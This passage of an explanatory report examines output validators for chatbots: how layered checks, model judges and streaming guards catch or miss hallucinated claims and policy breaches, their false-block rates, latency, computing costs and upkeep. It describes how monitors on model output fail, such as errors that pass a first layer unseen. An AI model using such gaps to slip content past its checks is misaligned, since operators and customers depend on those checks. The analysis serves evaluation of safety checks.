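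The system's design gives reason to doubt the 99% figure. The model judge sees only drafts that fail the similarity check, so neither layer catches an error in a draft that passes it. To remove 99% of severe compliance problems, the similarity check would have to send at least 99% of them to the judge. This is possible if such replies rarely resemble a help article, but a reply can closely resemble an article and still contain a harmful error. In the shoe shop, a draft promising inspection within "two working days" would match the returns article almost word for word, although the article allows ten.

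DoorDash's later work reduced errors in a different way. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* that a newer support bot was misreading data fields and suggesting policies that didn't exist. They suspected that the raw logs in its prompt were causing the errors, so they had the system condense the logs into a short, structured summary of the case. Hallucinations fell by 90% in simulated conversations. They say the result carried over to live traffic but give no live figures.

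The two reductions can't be added to give 99%, because they come from different versions of the service and probably from different measures. The second came from giving the drafting model better input, with no new check on replies. Warne and colleagues use the word "guardrail" for quality scores that must hold steady in simulation before a new version goes live, not for checks on replies.

DoorDash also compares its model judges with human labels, and revises each judge until its precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (the share of real problems it catches) pass a threshold. It hasn't published the precision and recall figures.

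LinkedIn's results support the same conclusion. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) compares several versions of a support agent on replayed and invented queries. Between 4.8% and 6.2% of replies from the simpler versions contained a claim that the help articles didn't support, compared with less than 0.1% from the full agent. The developers credit constraints on drafting that make the model rely on the retrieved articles over its general knowledge. A language model scored the replies, and at rates this low its mistakes could easily outnumber the real errors.

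Improvements like these make a validator less useful, because it has fewer errors to catch and a larger share of its flags are false alarms. An operator should therefore fix the prompt and the source material first, then measure whether a validator is still worth using.

### When every sentence needs a source

DoorDash's first layer passes a reply if the reply as a whole resembles an article. *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test in AIVA, a Mayo Clinic assistant for patients recovering from surgery. For each question, software fetches three passages from physician-approved material, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafts an answer. A checker compares each sentence of the draft with the passages and passes the draft only if every sentence has strong support. Another check looks for invented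 numbers and references.

Three physicians judged AIVA's replies to 250 invented queries. AIVA correctly answered 196 of the 200 questions about recovery, declined all 40 non-medical queries, and flagged all 10 emergencies, for an overall accuracy of 98.4%.

All four failures were incomplete or off-target answers, such as general advice that left out the warning signs. A sentence-by-sentence check can't catch this kind of omission. The physicians thought the potential for harm was low in all four cases, but a missing warning could cause serious harm in other cases.

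The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how much the checks contributed, because Haider and colleagues didn't test AIVA without them. An earlier version of AIVA, which chose from scripted answers, scored 93% to 98% on common questions. The newer version covers more topics and handles more varied wording, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a high score evidently didn't depend on this validator.

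Haider and colleagues report no false positives, which they define as cases where AIVA answered a question it should have declined. The figure doesn't cover good drafts that the checks blocked, and they don't report how many drafts the checks rejected.

AIVA gave a valid response to all 750 queries in the wider test, which included rewordings of the original 250. This is surprising for such a strict check, because the average reply had 5.4 sentences. If the checker wrongly rejected 1% of good sentences, independently of one another, about 5% of good replies would fail, or about 32 of the replies to the 600 recovery questions. Either the checker makes fewer mistakes than this, or AIVA retries or replaces failed drafts in a way the paper doesn't describe.

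An automated comparison with the source material found 4.4% of AIVA's content unsupported, even though every sentence was supposed to have passed the check. Some unsupported sentences may have passed by mistake. But the comparison relied on overlapping words, so it may also have counted true statements in new wording as unsupported. A second review by Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a similar figure, but this is weak confirmation because Gemini had written the replies.

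### Single replies and whole conversations

A conversation can break policy even if every statement in it has a source. Gong and Bamba (2026), in *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*, print a simulated conversation in which a customer reports that three cookies and some pulled pork are missing from an order. The bot offers $55 in credit, a $55 refund, or a new delivery with $10 in credit, and the customer takes the refund. DoorDash's model judges passed the conversation for "no hallucination" but failed it for "policy compliant action". Gong and Bamba don't explain the failure, and the judge could be wrong. If it was right, a validator that checked only for unsupported claims would have missed the policy violation.

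Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, tested directly whether better single replies lead to better completed tasks. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on about 1,000 invented customer-support conversations, then tested them on 84 others in two ways. In the first test, the model was given a correct conversation up to a certain point and produced the next step. In the second, it handled the whole conversation, and any mistakes it made carried over into later steps.

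| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Next text reply judged successful, average of four models | 33.2% | 58.4% |
| Next software action judged successful, average of four models | 17.8% | 23.7% |
| Tasks needing software actions completed, best model | 0 of 77 | 8 of 77 |
| Same tasks judged fully successful, any model | 0 of 77 | 0 of 77 |

The replies improved a great deal, but the rate of task success barely rose. One reason is that most of the improvement was in the text, while the tasks also required correct software actions. Another is that an early mistake affects every later step, and a test that restores the correct history before each step does not measure that effect.

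The tests also required each software action to match the reference exactly, and the simulated customer followed a fixed script even if the model had asked something else, so some reasonable conversations probably failed. Stronger models would do better too. The study is about training, not validators, so it doesn't show that checking replies fails to help with whole tasks. In *PolicyGuard*, a verifier raised the share of airline bookings that agents completed correctly every time.

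But the study is a good reason to measure results by conversation as well as by reply. Suppose 98% of a bot's replies are good and its mistakes are independent. Then 82% of ten-reply conversations will contain no mistakes. A validator that catches 80% of the bad replies, and always gets them fixed, raises this to 96%. But if it also blocks 2.5% of good replies, about 22% of conversations will contain at least one false block. Whether customers are better off overall depends on how a false block affects a conversation, which a test on single replies can't measure.

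Laskar and colleagues' training data gives a rough idea of how strict judges can be with whole conversations. They had GPT-5 write 1,800 conversations and kept only those that both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved. The two judges rejected 773, or 43%. Discarding good conversations does little harm when preparing training data, but a live service that stopped 43% of its conversations would be close to useless.

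### Comparisons on live users

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test in which some users received a redesigned conversational assistant and others did not. The redesign covered much more than checking, so the results can't be credited to a validator, but they show why the choice of measure matters.

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that offered to connect the user to a person | 9.56% | 2.49% |
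| Replies that transferred the user at their request | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Rate at which users were actually handed to a person | 8.56% | 8.20% |

Offers of a human agent fell by almost three-quarters, but handoffs hardly changed. A company that published only the drop in offers would have appeared to save a lot of staff time. The share of users who solved their problem without help rose by 5.1 percentage points, with a margin of error ranging from a 2-point loss to a 12-point gain. The gain was smaller but more certain in a later, larger rollout. The transfer figures exclude users whom a guardrail had sent to a person, the cases that could reveal false blocks.

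GOV.UK Chat is a British government service that answers questions from official guidance. *GOV.UK Chat understanding and addressing jailbreaking in our generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the service detects and blocks unsuitable output. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), the team reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. It attributes the rise to its data scientists' work and to better models. In a survey, 73% of users found the service useful and 64% were satisfied.

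GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. The other 12% may have gone unanswered because of missing guidance, unclear questions or blocked replies, so false blocks affected roughly 12% of in-scope questions at most. Most operators provide less information than this.

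Randomised trials with health outcomes are possible but need many patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one from 16 clinics in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. The model didn't talk to patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model's help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Thousands of patients weren't enough to settle whether a whole assistant helped, so tests with 60 scenarios or 250 questions can't settle whether a validator prevents harm.

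Researchers rarely test medical chatbots this way. The review *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* found that few studies compared clinical results and that safety reporting was limited.

### What the published accounts measure

An operator could estimate both error rates from a shadow deployment like Anthropic's by having staff judge samples of the drafts. To learn whether the validator helps customers, the operator would have to turn it on for a random half of them and compare their outcomes with those of the other half. The table shows how much of this the published accounts report, including those for Intercom's Fin and the in-car assistant AgentGuardUtil.

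| | Catch rate | False-block rate | Same system without the check | Outcomes for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE's guardrail agent | No; overall accuracy of 96% on older conversations | No | No; compared with clinicians | Ratings by actors |
| DoorDash's guardrail, 2024 | No; a 90% fall in hallucinations, with no method given | No | No details published | No |
| AIVA | No | No | No | No; invented queries only |
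| GOV.UK Chat | No | No; 12% of in-scope questions unanswered for any reason | No; accuracy before and after many changes | Usefulness and satisfaction, with no comparison group |
| Intercom's Fin | Partly; 6% of 148 known bad answers still passed | No | No | No |
| AgentGuardUtil | No | No | No; the baseline used a different model | Tasks completed for a simulated driver |

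## What does checking cost in waiting time, computing and upkeep?

Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the customer can start reading almost at once. When a validator checks the whole draft, the customer sees nothing until the check is over. If the shoe shop had shown its first draft word by word, the customer would have read the promise of Friday before the validator had a complete draft to check.

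### The average wait and the longest ones

Let *P* be the time for planning, *D* for drafting and *C* for checking, and let *q* be the chance that the draft fails. If the system rewrites a failed draft once and checks it again, the expected time is:

*P* + *D* + *C* + *q*(*D* + *C*)

Suppose planning takes 1 second, drafting 4 and checking 1, and 4% of drafts fail, which is about the share flagged in the earlier example with a base rate of 2%. The average wait is 1 + 4 + 1 + 0.04 × 5, or 6.2 seconds. Without the check, the first words would appear after little more than a second, as soon as the plan was ready. The check takes one second but delays the first word by about five, because the customer can no longer read while the model writes.

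Repair adds just 0.2 seconds to the average, but all of that extra time falls on a few people. If a quarter of the rewrites also fail and need another round, 1,000 customers wait as follows:

| Customers | Rewrites | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 960 | None | 6 seconds |
| 30 | One | 11 seconds |
| 10 | Two | 16 seconds |

The average is still only 6.25 seconds. Most flags in the earlier example were false alarms, so most of the 40 customers who waited longest would have been fine with the first draft.

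Model calls also vary in speed. If each call independently has a 5% chance of being unusually slow, a reply that needs three calls has a 14% chance of including a slow one. With one rewrite, the reply needs five calls and the chance rises to 23%. An operator should therefore track how long the slowest 1% of replies take, as well as the average time.

A check can take from a few hundredths of a second with a small guard model to 5 to 15 seconds with Amazon's solver-based product, and AgentGuardUtil's turns took six times as long as the baseline's. But extra model calls don't always add much time. In a test by zihaoliu, described in *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails made one call to check the request, one to write the reply and one to check the reply. The median time rose by 443 milliseconds, or 6.8%, although the author had expected it to triple. The increase was probably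 small because a checking call can return a word or two, while the drafting call has to write the whole reply. It was not statistically significant, so the true increase could be zero or well above half a second.

Published speeds may also be higher than a busy service would achieve. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with Nvidia, timed one request at a time, mostly on dedicated high-end hardware, so its results leave out time spent queuing behind other customers. It also tested the models only on users' prompts. A validator has more to read, since it needs the draft and often the source documents too.

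### Releasing a reply sentence by sentence

An operator can shorten the wait by checking each sentence as the model finishes it. PLLuM, a family of Polish language models built partly for public administration, comes with a checking layer called Guard that works either way. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, describe the two modes:

| | Whole reply | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
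| When text appears | After the full reply passes every check | After each sentence passes |
| What happens after a failure | The model rewrites the reply and Guard checks it again, or Guard sends a fixed text | Guard stops the reply and sends a refusal |
| What the customer has already seen | Nothing | Every sentence before the failure |

In the second mode, the shoe shop's customer would read "Thanks for sending the boots back!" followed by a refusal. They wouldn't see the false promise, but they would also miss the arrival date, which was in the same sentence. In the first mode, the customer would wait longer and get the repaired reply.

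Kocoń and colleagues turn repair off in the second mode because the customer may already have read part of the reply, and rewriting that part would mean deleting text from the screen. This is sometimes stricter than necessary. The failed sentence is still hidden, so a system could keep the sentences it has shown and have the model write a new continuation. That would work in the shoe shop example, but not in cases where the continuation had to contradict something the customer had already read.

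Guard combines keyword searches with three small classifiers that detect harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression. On test data, the harmful-content classifier caught 93.6% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged about 9% of neutral ones (calculated from the published figures). The aggression classifier was much weaker: it missed about a third of aggressive texts, and more than a third of its flags were wrong.

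An independent ethics board also wrote 1,600 prompts to test the whole system, 1,000 of which it should refuse and 600 of which it should answer. Kocoń and colleagues report the results in two rows:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts | 94% | 89% | 95% |
| Adversarial prompts | 94% | 97% | 92% |

These numbers are consistent if each row measures how well Guard identifies one kind of prompt. On that reading, Guard blocked about 920 of the 1,000 forbidden items (92%) and wrongly blocked about 30 of the 600 allowed ones (5%). Guard checks users' messages as well as replies, so some of these results don't come from checking drafts. The evaluation doesn't compare the two modes, give any timings or show how often repairs succeeded, so it can't show whether the longer wait is worthwhile.

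### Checking one sentence while the model writes the next

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, estimated the delay caused by three ways of releasing text. Their guard model takes 36 milliseconds per check, and their average reply has 160 tokens in 16 short chunks. The table gives the resulting delays for a model that writes 40 tokens a second.

| | First words appear | Reply complete |
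|---|---|---|
| No check | Almost at once | 4.00 seconds |
| One check at the end | 4.04 seconds | 4.04 seconds |
| Model pauses while the guard checks each chunk | 0.29 seconds | 4.58 seconds |
| Guard checks each chunk while the model writes the next | 0.29 seconds | 4.04 seconds |

The last method adds almost no delay because the model needs 250 milliseconds to write a chunk and the guard needs only 36 to check one. With a slower judge that took one second per check, checking would fall further behind with every chunk, and the reply would take about 16 seconds. With a single check at the end, the reply would take 5 seconds. A system could catch up by checking several sentences together, but then the customer would see new text less often.

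Checking a reply repeatedly from its first sentences can catch unsafe content early, but it gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. Yu and colleagues' guard recognised 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point, averaged over five test sets. GPT-5.5, with no special training for the job, flagged about 18% of safe replies.

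A partial reply can also be misleading. According to *FreoStream* (2026), guards block sensitive but harmless replies and miss some harmful ones because they lack the later text. For example, a reply might repeat a common myth about a medicine and then correct it. A guard that sees only the opening may mistake the reply for bad advice.

Training on unfinished text can reduce such errors. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor this way. After reading 18% of the text on average, it scored about as well as checks on complete replies. But the monitor was looking for harmful content, which often affects a whole reply from the start. A false refund date can be a single clause in the last sentence, so an early verdict would not help the shoe shop catch it.

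Rules that require something are an even worse fit. If a reply must include a warning, the validator can't detect that it is missing until the reply ends, and by then the customer has read the rest. Software can add a standard warning at the end, as Matveev's driving assistant does with toll notices. If the warning has to come first, or depends on the customer's case, the operator needs to hold the whole reply.

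### A fast check first, a slow one for the rest

A fast check can also save time by clearing most items and sending only the doubtful ones to a slow model. Anthropic's probe for weapons-related content does this. The best published timings come from SafeChat, a DoorDash system that screens messages between customers and delivery workers. It doesn't check drafts written by a model, and it is separate from the company's guardrail for its support bot.

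*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes two versions of DoorDash's message moderation system. The first had three layers: a free moderation service, which cleared about 90% of messages, then a fast language model, then a more precise one. After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million data points from this system to train its own small model, which replaced the first two layers. The small model now handles 99.8% of messages alone, most of them in under 300 milliseconds. The few it flags go to the precise language model and can take up to three seconds.

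If every cleared message took 300 milliseconds and every flagged one took three seconds, the average would be 0.31 seconds. Sending everything to the slow model could take ten times as long. The saving in model calls is larger. In Pereira's 2026 talk *SafeChat*, the volume is over 4 million messages a day, so at 0.2% the precise model sees about 8,000. (The talk puts the share more loosely, at under 10%.)

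As with DoorDash's reply guardrail, the slow language model never receives what the small, fast model wrongly clears. Pereira gives the example of abusive messages that used abbreviations. The small model passed them as safe, though the language model might have recognised them as abusive. If the first layer catches 90% of bad items and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the two together catch 81%.

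For model drafts, the benefit depends on how many the first layer can safely clear. If every draft gets a fast check of 0.1 seconds and 5% also need a slow check of 2 seconds, the average checking time is 0.2 seconds. If half need the slow check, the average is 1.1 seconds. Most messages to a delivery worker are plainly inoffensive, but a large share of a shop's replies may mention money or dates. The shop could use ordinary software to clear replies about opening hours and send anything with an amount, a date or a promise to the judge. Layered checking doesn't shorten the time the model takes to write the draft.

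### What the extra computing costs

Operators also pay for the computing each check uses, though prices have fallen quickly. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, one of a new class of "decision models" that return a choice, a score or a yes-or-no answer instead of written text. *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) reports the company's own figures of 70 to 500 milliseconds per answer and $0.042 per million tokens read, with no charge for output.

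*Jev-class decision models* (2026), from the comparison site Benchmark Heaven, which is still in beta, lists the cost of 1,000 decisions as $0.040 with Jev and $0.242 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model. Luna was more accurate, scoring 97 to Jev's 90. At Jev's listed price, $0.040 covers 1,000 decisions of about 950 tokens each. A validator that reads several help articles might need 5,000 tokens per draft, so checking 10,000 drafts with Jev would cost about $2.10.

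At these prices, the computing for a simple check costs little compared with staff time. Two dollars of an employee's time costs as much as more than 8,000 of Luna's decisions in that test. A more accurate judge can easily save more than it costs if it sends fewer good drafts to people. Computing costs more when the checks involve long reasoning and repeated rewriting, as with AgentGuardUtil, whose trials used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline's.

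*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety, cost and delay. Red Hat has a commercial interest in guardrails that run on its platform, and TypeSafe has one in Jev, so an operator should repeat any vendor's comparison on its own drafts before choosing.

### Keeping rules and tests up to date

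Suppose the shoe shop cuts its inspection time from ten working days to five. Someone has to change the returns article, the drafting prompt and any check that contains the old number. If the article changes but the check doesn't, the validator will block every correct reply about inspection time. The shop's test examples need new labels too, because a reply that promises ten days is now wrong.

Trained classifiers take more work to update than judges that read a written policy. Kocoń and colleagues can add a category to Guard without taking it offline, but they must first train another classifier. Even the weak aggression classifier used about 27,600 labelled texts for training and testing. DoorDash is on the ninth version of SafeChat's small model. When users complain, its safety staff report what the system missed, and engineers collect similar examples and retrain the model.

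Pereira recommends about 1,000 hand-labelled examples for testing. When DoorDash asked people to label more than that, they stopped paying attention and their labels became unreliable. But if 2% of drafts are bad, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 bad ones, and a validator that caught 16 of them could have a true catch rate from about 56% to 94%. The operator should therefore add known bad drafts to the test set, and measure the catch rate on the bad drafts and the false-block rate on the good ones.

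Cut-offs need testing as well. Saha (2026) warns in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often leave a decision model's cut-off at the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. A score of 0.50 may mean different things from different models, so replacing the decision model means setting the cut-off again.

### When the checker fails

Checkers can crash, run slowly or return answers that the software can't read. The operator has to decide in advance whether the system then sends drafts unchecked or stops sending them. AgentGuardUtil ignores crashed checks, while SafeChat switches to an outside company's slower model when DoorDash's own servers fail. If a model returns a badly formed answer, DoorDash's platform can also retry it a set number of times before reporting an error.

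For brief outages, sending drafts unchecked may do little harm. Suppose a validator is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month, so that 10 in every 10,000 drafts go out unchecked. With the error rates from the earlier example, this lets through about 0.16 extra errors per 10,000 drafts, or roughly one per 60,000. The same validator misses 40 errors per 10,000 drafts when it is working normally. Stopping the service during outages would prevent the 0.16 extra errors but leave 10 customers in 10,000 without a reply.

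If the validator is down, sending a draft unchecked is reasonable when the rule concerns tone, but not when a single error could injure somebody. An operator can set the policy for each rule separately. For example, a shoe shop could still send replies about opening hours during an outage, but pass questions about refunds to staff.

Time limits need more care than crashes. If the system sends any draft whose check takes longer than five seconds, the drafts it sends without a finished check may be mainly long or complicated ones, which take longest to check and could be the most likely to contain mistakes. Sending a fixed text or handing over the conversation is safer when a check runs out of time.

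### Prompts that grow with every fix

tianpan.co's *The Validator Trap*, an engineer's essay, describes a slower kind of cost. A validator catches a bad output, and somebody adds a line to the drafting prompt to prevent it. The next failure leads to another line. After a year, the prompt may have sixty lines about what the model must not do and three about its task, and nobody remembers why most of them are there.

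According to the essay, prompts typically grow by 5% to 10% a month, which would make them roughly two to three times as long after a year. It also claims that they often shrink by 30% to 50% after a first clean-up, with no measurable loss of quality. It gives no data for either claim. Concern about prompt growth is still reasonable, because in several of the tests described earlier, models followed a smaller share of their instructions as the number rose. A team that keeps adding instructions to satisfy one check could cause more failures on others.

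As a remedy, the essay recommends recording which incident led to each instruction, then removing instructions one at a time and rerunning the tests. If the results stay within normal variation, the instruction can be deleted. The essay recommends doing the same for validators, and repeating the process whenever the drafting model changes, because a newer model may no longer make the old mistakes.

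This works for common faults, such as badly formatted output, but it can lead the team to remove an instruction that prevents a rare fault. If an instruction prevents an error that would otherwise occur once in 1,000 replies, a test on 1,000 random replies without it has a 37% chance of showing no errors. To test such an instruction, the team needs examples based on the incident that led to it, which is another reason to keep the record.
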